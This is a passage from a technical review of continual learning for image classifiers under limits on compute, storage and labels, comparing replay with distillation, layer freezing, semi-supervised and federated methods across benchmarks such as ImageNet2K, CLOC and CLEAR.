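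The training settings may also have contributed. The landmark dataset has no validation set, so Prabhu and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on ImageNet. A method that needed a different learning rate on the landmarks would have been at a disadvantage.

The ranking did not depend on how finely Prabhu and colleagues divided the stream. They split the landmarks into 50 and then 200 steps while keeping the total at 2,000 iterations, or 40 and 10 iterations per step. Distillation got 27 and 7 iterations per step, and balanced replay outperformed it in both cases. Coverage in the last step was about 10% with 50 steps and 2.6% with 200. The GDumb paper had found that rankings changed drastically with the number of steps, but it did not hold total training constant. Prabhu and colleagues also got the same ranking on ImageNet2K with 50 and 200 steps, and with budgets of 100 and 1,200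 iterations. All of these checks compare replay with distillation, so they don't show how a different budget would affect sample selection or final-layer corrections.

### Correcting the final layer

Corrections to the final layer take almost no compute, so these methods got the full 400 or 100 iterations. Prabhu and colleagues tested five of them. Two apply during training. A cosine layer removes the influence of weight size, and ACE leaves some classes out of the loss. The other three adjust the scores after training and were tried only on the class-incremental stream.

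The cosine layer and ACE helped in the early steps of the shuffled stream, when the new classes had few images, but balanced replay later caught up. On the class-incremental stream, no correction beat balanced replay. BiC came fairly close, but WA, which rescales the weights of the new classes, did badly.

The paper counts these results among the failures of existing methods under a compute budget, but the corrections take no extra compute, so a shortage of it can hardly be the reason. More likely, there was little left to correct. Researchers designed these methods for small buffers, where new images far outnumber old ones. A learner that keeps everything and draws equally from every class doesn't have this imbalance. The result therefore comes from the unlimited storage, and would probably be much the same with a generous budget.

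Additions to replay that take little compute can still be useful when storage is limited. *Forget Less, Retain More* (2025) adds a loss term to replay with buffers of various sizes and finds that the term still helps with about half the usual compute.

The ACE curves do not test the published method, which treats incoming samples differently from replayed ones. Prabhu and colleagues treated all samples as incoming, and *BudgetCL* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), the code repository for the paper, lists this under "discovered mistakes". When the learner samples from everything it has stored, incoming samples are such a small fraction that the published version of ACE becomes practically the same as the ordinary loss.

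### The reference run

Prabhu and colleagues compared the continual learners with a reference run called ERM-Naive to see how much they lose by receiving their data in portions. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which here means ordinary training on a fixed dataset. At step t, the reference run starts afresh and trains on everything stored so far for C × t iterations, the same total that a continual learner has used by then. At step 20 of ImageNet2K, this total is 8,000 iterations, or five passes over 2.4 million images.

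The slides describe the reference run as training "from scratch". This presumably means starting again from the ImageNet-1K weights, because the paper uses them in all its experiments. The 400 iterations at step 1 are less than half a pass over the data, which would be far too little to train a ResNet-50 from random weights.

The reference run isn't a practical alternative if the service needs an updated model at every step, because its compute, like that of full replay, adds up to 10.5 times the continual learner's total over 20 steps. It estimates what the same compute could achieve if all the data had been available from the start. On the shuffled ImageNet2K stream, it beat every sampling method in the comparison.

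Much of the gap to the reference run may come from undertraining on recent data rather than from forgetting. By step 20, the reference run has used every image five times, while uniform replay has used each ImageNet-1K image 6.8 times and each of the newest images only 0.25 times. The two causes can be distinguished on ImageNet2K, because forgetting would lower accuracy on the ImageNet-1K classes and undertraining would lower it on the new ones. The landmarks have only one accuracy figure, so the two can't be separated there.

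### Training only the last layer

Another way to fit more iterations into the budget is to train less of the network. If the learner freezes everything except the last layer, it needs no backward pass through the rest, so an iteration takes about a third of the compute. Prabhu and colleagues therefore allowed 300 iterations per step on the landmarks instead of 100. They tried two starting networks, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other trained first on Instagram-1B, a collection of about a billion Instagram photographs.

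Training only the last layer finished 23.73 points behind training the whole network when the weaker network was used, and 9.45 points behind with the stronger one. Training only the last layer of the stronger network also beat training all of the weaker one, by 8.08 points on average over the steps.

The starting network matters a great deal, but even with the stronger one, training the whole network is still the better choice when the budget allows 100 full iterations per step. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for pretraining. The learner processes 3 million images over the entire landmark stream, and a single pretraining pass over a billion photographs processes more than 300 times as many. Leaving this out is reasonable for someone who downloads a pretrained network, but less so for an organisation that has to train its own.

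The allowance of 300 iterations may be too strict because it assumes that every iteration repeats the forward pass through the frozen layers. This is necessary if the learner augments its images by randomly cropping or flipping them each time, since their features then change with every use. Without augmentation, the learner could compute each image's features once and store them. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that the standard way of training a last layer also repeats this forward pass.

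Storing features would save a lot of compute. Computing them for the 29,000 new landmark images takes about as much compute as 6 full iterations, out of a budget of 100. Training a last layer on stored features takes so little compute that the remaining 94 would be enough for dozens of passes over the whole collection, even at step 20, so coverage would no longer be a limit. However, the features would never improve, and the gap of 23.73 points suggests that ImageNet-1K features are a poor basis for recognising landmarks. More training of the last layer can't add information that the frozen network doesn't extract.

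*CIFNet* (2025) takes this approach further by freezing a pretrained network and updating the classifier with an exact formula, so it needs no gradient steps during the stream. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested a similar classifier, computed from the class averages and covariance of frozen features. On a dataset of car models, it reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 18.2% for a method that keeps fine-tuning the network and 86.9% for training on all the data at once. Neither continual method stored old images, so the result shows how poorly fine-tuning can perform without replay, but not which approach is better for a learner that keeps all its data.

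Freezing the pretrained layers does not prevent forgetting by itself. A last layer that learns by gradient steps from a changing stream can still forget, so it still needs replay. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Training only the last layer ended at 23.1% accuracy. Training the whole network, with a learning rate a hundred times lower for the pretrained layers than for the last one, ended at 62.1%. The compute budgets weren't equal, because training the whole network takes about three times as much compute per image, but the difference in accuracy is large.

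### One network, tested part by part

All the main experiments by Prabhu and colleagues use a pretrained ResNet-50. A network that starts from random weights has to learn its features during the stream, and 400 iterations per step would be very little for that. The ranking of methods could be different for such a network, or for architectures that learn more slowly.

Prabhu and colleagues also tested components rather than complete systems. LUCIR, for example, combines a cosine layer, a distillation loss and a rule for picking hard examples, but they tested a cosine layer and a cosine distillation loss separately, each added to balanced replay. Components that don't help on their own might still help together, although distillation would add compute to any combination that included it. The paper's claim that existing methods fail "with no exception" is therefore broader than its evidence.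 The experiments support only the claim that, for a pretrained image classifier that stores everything, none of the tested additions reliably improved on class-balanced replay at equal compute.

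## A stream that does not wait for training

Prabhu and colleagues chose the compute budget in the experiments above, but in a deployed system it is often limited by how fast new data arrives while the model is still training. In 2023, Ghunaim and colleagues built a benchmark with this constraint. Its stream runs at a fixed speed, and a method whose update takes longer than one stream step misses the data that arrives in the meantime.

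### The dataset

The benchmark uses CLOC (Continual Localization), a dataset that Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). It contains 39 million Flickr photographs dated between 2007 and 2014 and sorted by time. The model has to predict which of 712 regions of the world each photograph was taken in.

The CLOC task is hard even without a stream. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), ordinary training on shuffled CLOC data reaches only 10–20% accuracy on held-out images. The mix of places and subjects changes a lot over the years, so the dataset needs no artificial task boundaries.

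### The protocol

The photographs arrive in batches of 128, which makes about 305,000 batches. Each one goes through the same steps:

1. The current model predicts a location for every photograph in the batch.
2. The benchmark reveals the correct labels and scores the predictions.
3. If the learner is free, it starts training on the batch, together with images from its replay buffer.
4. The next batch arrives on schedule. If the learner is still training, it predicts this batch with its old weights and never trains on it as new data.

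The score is online accuracy, the share of all incoming photographs, including those in skipped batches, that the model labels correctly before it sees their labels.

Ghunaim and colleagues define a method's relative complexity as the compute it needs for one update divided by the compute available in one stream step. In their "fast stream", plain replay has a relative complexity of 1, so it can train on every batch. A method with relative complexity k skips k − 1 batches per update on average, so it trains on 1/k of the stream.

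| Method | What it adds to an ordinary update | Relative complexity | Batches skipped per update | Share of stream trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | nothing | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| LwF | distillation from the earlier model | 4/3 | 1/3 | 75% |
| RWalk | a penalty on changing important weights | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| MIR | a search for the stored samples most disturbed by new data | 5/2 | 3/2 | 40% |
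| PoLRS | extra copies of the network with other learning rates | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| GSS | a comparison of sample gradients to keep the buffer varied | about 6 | about 5 | 17% |

Distillation gets its correct figure of 4/3 here, unlike in the experiments with 400 iterations.

RWalk takes twice as long as plain replay to train on a batch. It is still training on batch 1 when batch 2 arrives, so it predicts batch 2 with its original weights and skips it for training. It then trains on batch 3 and skips batch 4. By the end it has trained on about 19.5 million new photographs, while plain replay has trained on all 39 million. From batch 2 onward, it also makes every prediction with older weights than plain replay does, which matters if the stream is changing.

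With a buffer of 40,000 images, plain replay reached 20.27% online accuracy on the fast stream. All the slower methods did worse, and GSS, the slowest, came last with 9.10%. The buffer holds about 0.1% of the stream, so this benchmark limits storage as well as compute.

### Missed data or a poor method

GSS might score badly because it misses five sixths of the data or because it chooses samples poorly. Ghunaim and colleagues ran two controls to separate these explanations.

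In one control, plain replay was slowed until it skipped as many batches as the rival. The two methods then train on the same amount of new data and predict with equally old weights. If plain replay still wins, missed data can't be the whole reason for the rival's poor score. If the rival wins, its extra computation improves each update, but not by enough to make up for the batches it skips.

The other control uses a slow stream, in which even the expensive method has time to train on every batch. Plain replay would finish each step early, so Ghunaim and colleagues let it make extra updates until it had used as much compute as the expensive method. Both methods see all the data, so missed batches cannot explain a difference between them, as they could on the fast stream. The control therefore tests whether the expensive method's extra computation helps more than additional ordinary training.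 Ghunaim and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they considered was competitive with plain replay.

More recent results make it possible to repeat the first control on other datasets. Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, tested the same methods at three budgets. Their highest budget covers one training pass over the incoming images alone. Plain replay also trains on stored images, so even at this budget it can use only every second batch, and all the relative complexities are twice those in the table above. At the middle budget they are three times as high, and at the lowest six times. As a result, different methods at different budgets sometimes train on the same share of the stream. These are their online accuracies on CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100, two date-ordered image datasets:

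| One update per … batches | Method and budget | CLEAR-10 (%) | CLEAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain replay, high | 85.25 | 73.06 |
| 2.67 | LwF, high | 82.48 | 69.58 |
| 3 | Plain replay, medium | 80.66 | 66.89 |
| 4 | LwF, medium | 78.39 | 62.24 |
| 4 | RWalk, high | 78.01 | 60.56 |
| 6 | Plain replay, low | 69.09 | 52.19 |
| 6 | RWalk, medium | 69.05 | 51.90 |
| 8 | LwF, low | 65.71 | 44.71 |
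| 12 | RWalk, low | 51.67 | 30.55 |
| 12 | GSS, high | 51.43 | 30.60 |
| 18 | GSS, medium | 31.66 | 18.82 |
| 36 | GSS, low | 16.07 | 4.76 |

Accuracy falls steadily as updates become rarer, and which of the four methods makes the updates hardly matters. At the medium budget on CLEAR-100, RWalk is 15 points behind plain replay, but the gap shrinks to 0.3 points when plain replay skips the same number of batches. On these two datasets, the additions in LwF, RWalk and GSS neither helped nor hurt, and the methods lost to plain replay because they missed data.

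The pattern does not hold everywhere. On CIFAR-100, with one update per six batches, plain replay scored 19.43% and RWalk 8.19%, so the penalty on weight changes hurt performance substantially. At the same update rate, PoLRS trailed plain replay by 2 to 9 points on all four datasets.

Two methods in the same experiment beat plain replay at equal compute. ACE, the loss that leaves some classes out, was ahead by 1.8 to 10.5 points on both CLEAR datasets at every budget, but behind on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. aL-SAR, which saves compute by freezing some layers, beat plain replay on three of the four datasets at the lowest budget. The methods that consistently lose to plain replay on a fast stream are those that use a lot of extra compute on each update.

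### A classifier that never looks at the picture

Online accuracy is a seriously flawed measure of learning. People tend to upload several photographs from the same place together, so consecutive images often have the same correct label.

In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters with a "blind" classifier, which ignores the image and predicts the most common label among the last few. Using the last ten labels, it reached 17% online accuracy on CLOC. On the Google Landmarks stream, which has more than 10,000 classes, repeating the previous label was right half the time.

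The blind classifier's 17% is only about three points below plain replay's 20.27% on the fast stream and well above GSS's 9.10%. The comparison is not exact, because the blind classifier sees a new label after every photograph, while Ghunaim and colleagues' models receive labels in batches of 128. The blind classifier would score lower if it received labels in batches too.

Neural networks can use the same shortcut. Hammoud and colleagues built a method called OverAdapt, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network on only the newest images. They compared it with training the whole network by uniform replay from a store of everything seen so far. To measure retention, they tested the final model on held-out images from the entire period of the stream.

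| Method | Landmarks: online (%) | Landmarks: retention (%) | CLOC: online (%) | CLOC: retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Uniform replay | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt has far higher online accuracy, but it has forgotten almost everything. The two methods start from different pretrained networks, but this is not the main cause of this result. When Hammoud and colleagues trained the whole network on only the newest images, online accuracy was still 78% on the landmarks and 24% on CLOC, and retention was again very low.

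Cai and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They reported results for a blind classifier and removed some of the short-term correlations when scoring. Most later work scored the unfiltered stream instead. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, for example, nearly doubles the previous best accuracy on unfiltered CLOC, but this score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the gain comes from runs of identical labels.

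Hammoud and colleagues propose replacing online accuracy with near-future accuracy. After training on the sample at time t, the model is tested on the sample at t + 1 + S instead of t + 1. S is the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. CLOC averages roughly 13,000 photographs a day, so its shift is little more than a day, and the distribution has hardly any time to change.

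With this metric, the ranking reversed. Methods that trained on only the newest images lost about 70 points on the landmarks and at least 20 on CLOC, while uniform replay scored about the same as before. Hammoud and colleagues tried filling half of each batch with the newest images and half with random older ones. On the landmarks, this mixture fell between the two pure strategies in online accuracy but nearly matched uniform replay in near-future accuracy.

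### What survives of the fast-stream result

The flaw in online accuracy probably exaggerates how much slow methods lose. In the fast stream, plain replay predicts each batch with a model that has just trained on the previous one. The GSS model last trained on a batch that arrived 6 to 11 steps earlier, so it has less chance to benefit from runs of identical labels. Some of the 11-point gap between them may therefore come from training on more recent labels rather than from recognizing places better.

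The control with equal delays removes this advantage because both methods have equally old labels. The slow-stream control is more vulnerable because extra updates let plain replay fit the newest photographs more closely, which can raise online accuracy even if the model learns nothing that stays useful.

Hammoud and colleagues repeated the fast-stream test with near-future accuracy, unlimited storage and one update per incoming batch. On the landmarks, the best method was ACM, at 29%. It compares each image's features with stored ones and takes the labels of the closest matches, without training a network. Training only the last layer came second, at 21%. On CLOC, plain replay and replay with a cosine layer tied for first at about 13%.

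These results support the finding that simple methods do well when compute is very tight, but the test included no compute-heavy methods. Hammoud and colleagues left out distillation because it had already proved ineffective in the earlier budget experiments. They also did not retest RWalk, MIR, PoLRS or GSS, so the ranking of those methods on CLOC is still based on online accuracy. The ImageNet2K results are better evidence on distillation and compute-heavy sample selection because they use held-out test images, and they also favor simple methods.

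In this version of the fast stream, the learner also never trains on about half of the images it stores. Each update draws as many random images from the store as have just arrived. By the rehearsal formula given earlier, an image from step s gets about ln(T/s) draws by the final step T, so the chance that it gets none is about s/T. Averaged over the stream, that chance is one half, which for CLOC amounts to almost 20 million unused photographs.

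Hammoud and colleagues' slow stream allows five updates per batch on CLOC, which cuts the share of photographs left unused to about a sixth. With five times the compute, replay with a cosine layer reached 16% near-future accuracy, only about 3 points more than on the fast stream. Many of the unused photographs were probably redundant, at least for predicting the next day's uploads. Extra updates helped more on the landmark images, which are far fewer per class. The same method reached 38% there with ten updates per batch, while no method got above 29% with one.

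### Real clocks and late labels

Relative complexity measures the speed of the stream in units of a baseline method, and Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, object to this. A camera delivers frames at the same rate whatever network processes them, but in Ghunaim and colleagues' protocol, a baseline that needs twice the compute makes the simulated stream half as fast. *DuoCL* shows the effect clearly. Arockiaraj and colleagues define the budget per batch in physical terms, as

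available compute = P × b / r

where P is the device's speed in operations per second, b is the batch size and r is the number of samples arriving per second. They then set the budgets to one, two or three forward passes of whichever network they are testing. The CLEAR experiments use a larger network than the CIFAR ones, and their budget per image is about 110 times as high.

Sreeram and colleagues instead measure time in milliseconds. They study test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabelled data while making predictions. An earlier benchmark, *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023), also lets slow methods miss data, but rounds each method's relative slowness up to a whole number. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds per batch misses half of them, the same as one that takes 200. Sreeram and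 colleagues fix this by holding each batch in memory until the next one arrives, so a method that finishes slightly late can still use it.

In one of their tests, a skipped batch gets no prediction, and the score is the share of batches served times the accuracy on those batches. A method that serves half the batches must be twice as accurate as an unadapted model to match its score. Across 240 tests with various time limits, the method that most often won without a limit lost 211 times. *StreamDR* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI assistants that process live video, where a slower model handles fewer frames.

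Labels can also arrive late. The original protocol reveals them right after each prediction, but a real system may wait days for someone to check its answers. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies late labels on CLOC and three other timestamped datasets. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps each sample in a queue until its label arrives, then scores the prediction the model made when the sample came in. The delay makes it harder to score well by repeating recent labels, since the most recent ones are not yet known.

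### Using every batch without a full update

As an alternative to skipping data, *Ferret* (2025) handles a fast stream by splitting training into stages that run in parallel, so the learner can start on new data before it has finished with the old. This reduces delays but needs more memory.

Arockiaraj and colleagues take a different route in *DuoCL*. The network has to compute features for every incoming image anyway in order to predict its label. Once the labels are known, DuoCL adds these features to two running totals:

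G ← G + FᵀF and C ← C + FᵀY

F holds the features of the batch, one row per image, and Y marks the correct classes. (C is a matrix here, not the compute budget.) The weights of the last layer are then W = (G + λI)⁻¹C, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Updating the totals takes about 1% of even the lowest training budget, so every batch is used. A slower process trains the rest of the network on a sample of recent images. Because this changes the features, DuoCL estimates how they have shifted and adjusts the old totals accordingly.

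On CLEAR-100, DuoCL scored 83.96% at the highest budget and 83.92% at the lowest, while plain replay fell from 73.06% to 52.19%. These are online accuracies. Arockiaraj and colleagues also ran a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, where they measured accuracy at the end of the stream. With a pretrained vision transformer and memory for 500 images, DuoCL reached 87.78% and plain replay 44.85%. Most of the advantage came from the running totals, since a version that never updated the rest of the network reached 85.55%. The totals summarise every image in the stream at a fixed size, so the learner keeps some information from old data without replaying it. The approach depends on good pretrained features, and the small buffer puts plain replay at a disadvantage it would not have if it could store everything.

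## Budgets that count operations, storage and labels

DuoCL stores running totals as well as images, and other methods store old copies of the network, so a fair comparison has to count storage as well as compute. Seo, Koh and Choi (2025), in *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling*, gave every method the same number of FLOPs and the same number of bytes. Other researchers have also limited the number of labels, which people usually have to supply.

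### Counting operations

Even among single-pass methods, the work per update varies widely, as Seo and colleagues found by comparing it with plain replay:

| Method | Extra work per update | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | none | 1 |
| DER | matching stored outputs | about 1 |
| MEMO | training layers added for new tasks | 1.5 |
| OCS | computing gradients to choose samples | 2 |
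| X-DER | four more forward passes, on altered images | 2.3 |
| MIR | forward and backward passes for candidate samples | 4.1 |
| CCL-DC | training with a second network on altered images | 4.7 |

DER is a form of distillation, yet it takes almost no extra compute. It stores the network's outputs for each image and later trains the network to match them, so it needs more storage but never has to run the old model again.

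These multiples depend on the set-up; Ghunaim and colleagues put MIR at 2.5 times plain replay. The absolute figures are even less reliable. The appendix lists 1.71 teraFLOPs per sample for plain replay, but a whole run on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 takes only 164 teraFLOPs, or about 3.3 billion operations per incoming image. Each incoming image triggers one update on a batch of 16. If a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, the forward pass takes about 68 million operations per image. That matches the usual figure for ResNet-32, the network used here, only if a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation. Many papers count them as two, so FLOP budgets from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same training.

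FLOP counts also don't measure how efficiently the hardware runs. A GPU usually processes one large batch faster than several small ones with the same total FLOPs, and it can spend much of its time moving data instead of calculating. In the GRASP timings, MIR took nearly six times as long as uniform replay, although the different set-up may account for some of the gap.

### Counting bytes

The smallest storage budget in these experiments is 7.6 MB. The network takes up 1.76 MB of this, which leaves room for 2,000 CIFAR images. One more copy of the network takes as much space as 603 images. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also stores the old weights and an importance value for each, which together take the space of two copies, so it can keep only 794 images.

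| Method | What it stores besides images | CIFAR-10 images, 7.6 MB | CLEAR-10 images, about 575 MB | ImageNet images, about 5.8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | nothing | 2,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| DER | outputs for each image | 1,974 | 3,999 | 38,964 |
| CCL-DC | a second network | 1,397 | 3,987 | 39,703 |
| EWC | old weights and their importance | 794 | 3,972 | 39,406 |

When the budget counts bytes, EWC can store 60% fewer images at the smallest budget, but only 1.5% fewer on ImageNet and 0.7% fewer on CLEAR-10. Older comparisons with tiny buffers therefore gave methods that store extra networks a large hidden advantage. For a learner that keeps all its data, a second network adds little to the total storage. *LibContinual* also includes a common memory budget, and Li and colleagues found that many methods did significantly worse under this and two other realistic constraints.

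### Freezing layers for some batches

Seo and colleagues' method, aL-SAR, saves compute by freezing the first n layers of the network on some batches. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so it can stop when it reaches the frozen layers. This saves at most about two thirds of an update's compute, as does training only the last layer.

To decide how many layers to freeze, aL-SAR estimates how much each layer would learn from a batch. Its measure is the layer's average squared gradient, known as the trace of the Fisher information. For each possible n, it then calculates

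net gain = (best information per FLOP × backward FLOPs saved) − information lost on this batch

The first term estimates how much the network could learn later with the saved compute. If no value of n gives a positive result, the whole network trains.

In an invented example, a network has four equal layers, each taking 1 unit of compute in the forward pass and 2 in the backward pass. On an ordinary batch, the layers would gain 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of information, from first to last. Training all four gives 12 units of information for 12 of compute. Freezing the first two gives 9 for 8, the best rate, at 1.125 units of information per unit of compute.

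| Layers frozen | Value of compute saved | Net gain, ordinary batch | Net gain, familiar batch (half the information) | Net gain, unfamiliar batch (three times the information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −4.50 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 3.75 | −11.25 |
| 4 | 9.00 | −3.00 | 3.00 | −27.00 |

The learner would freeze two layers for the ordinary batch, three for the familiar one and none for the unfamiliar one. It trains all layers on every fourth batch to keep the estimates up to date.

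On CIFAR-10, adaptive freezing cut compute by 15% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Freezing the first 8 of 32 layers throughout saved the same amount but lowered final accuracy from 72.4% to 67.7%. Freezing a random number of layers, up to 16, saved slightly less and ended at 70.5%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from varying which layers are frozen.

Savings were similar for a pretrained vision transformer (14%) but only 3% for one that started from random weights, because it still had too much to learn. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes text and images, freezing saved 5% to 9% in four tests. The paper's text gives about 12%, which its tables don't support.

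### Replaying what the network has used least recently

The other half of aL-SAR is a sampling rule that needs no scoring pass. For each stored sample, the learner counts how often it has trained on that sample, and the count fades over time. It then adjusts the count for training on other samples:

adjusted count = own count + Σ (similarity of class y to the sample's class × total count of class y)

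The sum runs over all classes, and similarity means how closely the gradients of two classes align. Training on other cats therefore raises a cat picture's count, while training on a class whose gradients point the opposite way lowers it. The probability of drawing a sample is proportional to e^(−adjusted count / T), where the constant T controls how strongly the rule favours samples with low counts.

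Seo and colleagues tested the parts of this rule on a stream whose mix of classes shifts gradually. "Average" is the mean accuracy over the whole stream.

| Sampling rule | CIFAR-10 average (%) | CIFAR-10 final (%) | CIFAR-100 average (%) | CIFAR-100 final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.8 | 70.1 | 32.0 | 37.8 |
| Fewest uses in total | 56.2 | 69.4 | 30.7 | 36.5 |
| Fewest recent uses | 62.7 | 71.1 | 33.8 | 39.3 |
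| Fewest recent uses, adjusted for similar classes | 64.6 | 72.4 | 37.6 | 42.7 |

Favouring samples with the fewest total uses does worse than drawing at random. Old samples have accumulated high counts, so the learner stops replaying them and forgets them. Letting the counts decay over time fixes this. This supports the earlier suggestion that forgetting depends more on how recently and how often the network replays a sample than on the total number of replays.

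The rule adds 5% to the compute in Seo and colleagues' table, although they describe it as free. That is far less compute than scoring candidates takes, and freezing saves more than the rule adds. The compute needed to update the counts grows with the store, but even for 1.3 million images each update would take only a few million operations, while training on a batch of 256 ImageNet images takes over a trillion.

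### Where plain replay wins and where it loses

At equal FLOPs and bytes, plain replay beat all ten older methods on CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100. This agrees with the finding of Prabhu and colleagues that simple replay is hard to beat at equal compute. ImageNet gave a different result:

| Method | ImageNet average (%) | ImageNet final (%) | CLEAR-100 average (%) | CLEAR-100 final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
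| Plain replay | 20.0 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| MIR | 7.5 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| X-DER | 27.5 | 34.5 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| LiDER with X-DER | 27.7 | 34.7 | 28.8 | 39.9 |
| aL-SAR | 33.2 | 35.0 | 38.7 | 47.6 |

With the same total compute, X-DER and LiDER beat plain replay on ImageNet by more than 7 points in average accuracy, even though each of their updates takes 2.3 times as much compute. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, but a lead that large is unlikely to be chance. Extra computation per update can therefore improve accuracy under a fixed compute budget, at least with a buffer of about 40,000 images.

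aL-SAR beat plain replay on all three datasets and used 17% to 23% fewer FLOPs. On ImageNet, it led by 13 points on average but by only 2.4 at the end, so its main advantage was learning faster while the stream ran. The advantage also depends on the stream. When CIFAR classes arrived in separate groups, aL-SAR raised average accuracy by 1 to 3 points over random sampling, but the final differences were under 1 point and within the variation between runs.

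Most of these tests used limited buffers. Seo and colleagues also tested aL-SAR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with unlimited storage and report that it performed even better. A plausible reason is that a larger store gives a sampling rule more useful samples to choose from. These results make aL-SAR an exception to the earlier finding that no sampling rule clearly beats balanced replay. They also fit the explanation that compute-heavy rules lose mainly because of the compute they use for scoring.

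### Few labels and limited training

When labels are scarce, a learner with enough compute can train on its labelled data too many times. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) studied streams in which only 0.5% to 5% of the images have labels. The learner stores every labelled image and has a fixed compute budget per step, measured in FLOPs but expressed as a number of ordinary iterations. The network is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

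Their main dataset, ImageNet10k, has 9.8 million images in 9,459 classes, none of them from ImageNet-1K. It arrives in 20 class-incremental steps of about 491,000 images, of which 1% (4,900) have labels. The budget for each step is 500 iterations of 1,024 images, or 512,000 images in total. If half of each batch came from the new labelled images, the learner would use each one about 52 times. Even at step 20, the budget would allow five passes over all the stored labelled images.

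Zhang and colleagues name two causes of failure:

- **Overfitting to the labelled data.** With 1% of labels, replay improves up to about 400 iterations per step and then gets worse, because it trains on the few new labelled images too many times.
- **Too little computation.** Below 400 iterations, replay has too little time to learn. At the start of a step, accuracy on old classes drops and then recovers as replay continues, and a short step can end before the recovery is complete. Methods that learn from unlabelled images suffer more. One of them, CaSSLe, originally trained for 500 epochs per task and was still far behind with 2,500 iterations.

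Their method, DietCL, divides the budget equally among three kinds of data. New labelled images train the classifier to distinguish the current step's classes from each other. New unlabelled images train the network to reconstruct masked parts of an image. Stored labelled images, balanced across time steps, train it to distinguish all classes seen so far. DietCL spends any compute beyond a threshold, chosen by validation, on the stored images alone. Zhang and colleagues chose reconstruction because the main alternative, contrastive learning, processes two versions of each image and would halve the number of updates.

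| Dataset | Labelled images per step | Iterations per step | Replay, final (%) | DietCL, final (%) | Training on all data at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet10k | 4,900 | 500 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| CLOC | 9,500 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Google Landmarks | 1,450 | 600 | 22.8 | 24.3 | 38.2 |

Replay again beat every older method, including three designed to use unlabelled data. DietCL beat replay at equal compute by 1.3 to 1.9 points, less than the 2% to 4% stated in the paper's introduction. Only about half of the gain on ImageNet10k comes from unlabelled images. Adding the loss on current classes raised accuracy from 15.0% to 15.8%, balancing the stored images brought it to 16.0%, and the unlabelled images brought it to 16.8%. The first two changes do not require unlabelled data.

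As labels become more common, training replaces them as the scarce resource. With 500 iterations per step, DietCL improved as the share of labelled images rose from 0.5% to 5%, but not from 5% to 10%. This fits the amount of labelled data the budget can cover. At step 20, the whole budget would allow about one pass over the labelled store at 5% but only half a pass at 10%, so more labels would be of little use without more training.

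DietCL's average accuracy also fell only modestly, from 24.9% to 22.2%, when Zhang and colleagues divided the same total compute among 100 steps instead of 20. But in their tests of label rate and stream length, they compared DietCL only with CaSSLe and GDumb. Replay was much stronger than either in the main experiment, so these tests don't show whether DietCL keeps its lead over replay when the label rate or stream length changes.

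### Devices that cannot pool their data

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the updated weights to a server. In the basic method, FedAvg, the server averages these weights and sends the result back. The data never leaves the devices, so each needs its own storage and training budget.

*Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen such methods on six image datasets, with limits on storage, computation and labels. On CIFAR-10, with 20 devices, the limits ranged from 0 to 1,000 stored samples, from 300 to 1,000 gradient steps and from 10% to 100% of the data labelled.

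They justify the storage limit by price, since iPhone storage costs about 49 cents per gigabyte, eight times as much as storage on a computer's solid-state drive. But their largest buffer, 300 photographs of 300 by 300 pixels, takes up about 81 MB uncompressed, which costs 4 cents at the iPhone price. There may be other reasons to limit storage on phones, but price doesn't justify buffers this small.

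With ample resources, several specialised methods beat simple replay. FedAvg with replay reached 42.3% on CIFAR-10, while CFeD, which uses distillation, reached 46.5% and FedCIL, which replays artificial images from a generator, reached 45.4%. The order changed when Li, Wang and colleagues cut all three resources at once:

| Method | Handwritten and printed digits: ample (%) | Digits: scarce (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: ample (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: scarce (%) |
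|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80.1 | 72.0 | 32.9 | 16.1 |
| FedWeIT | 81.7 | 71.6 | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| FOT | 83.0 | 71.0 | 34.2 | 10.4 |
| FedCIL | 85.1 | 54.9 | 29.0 | 4.1 |

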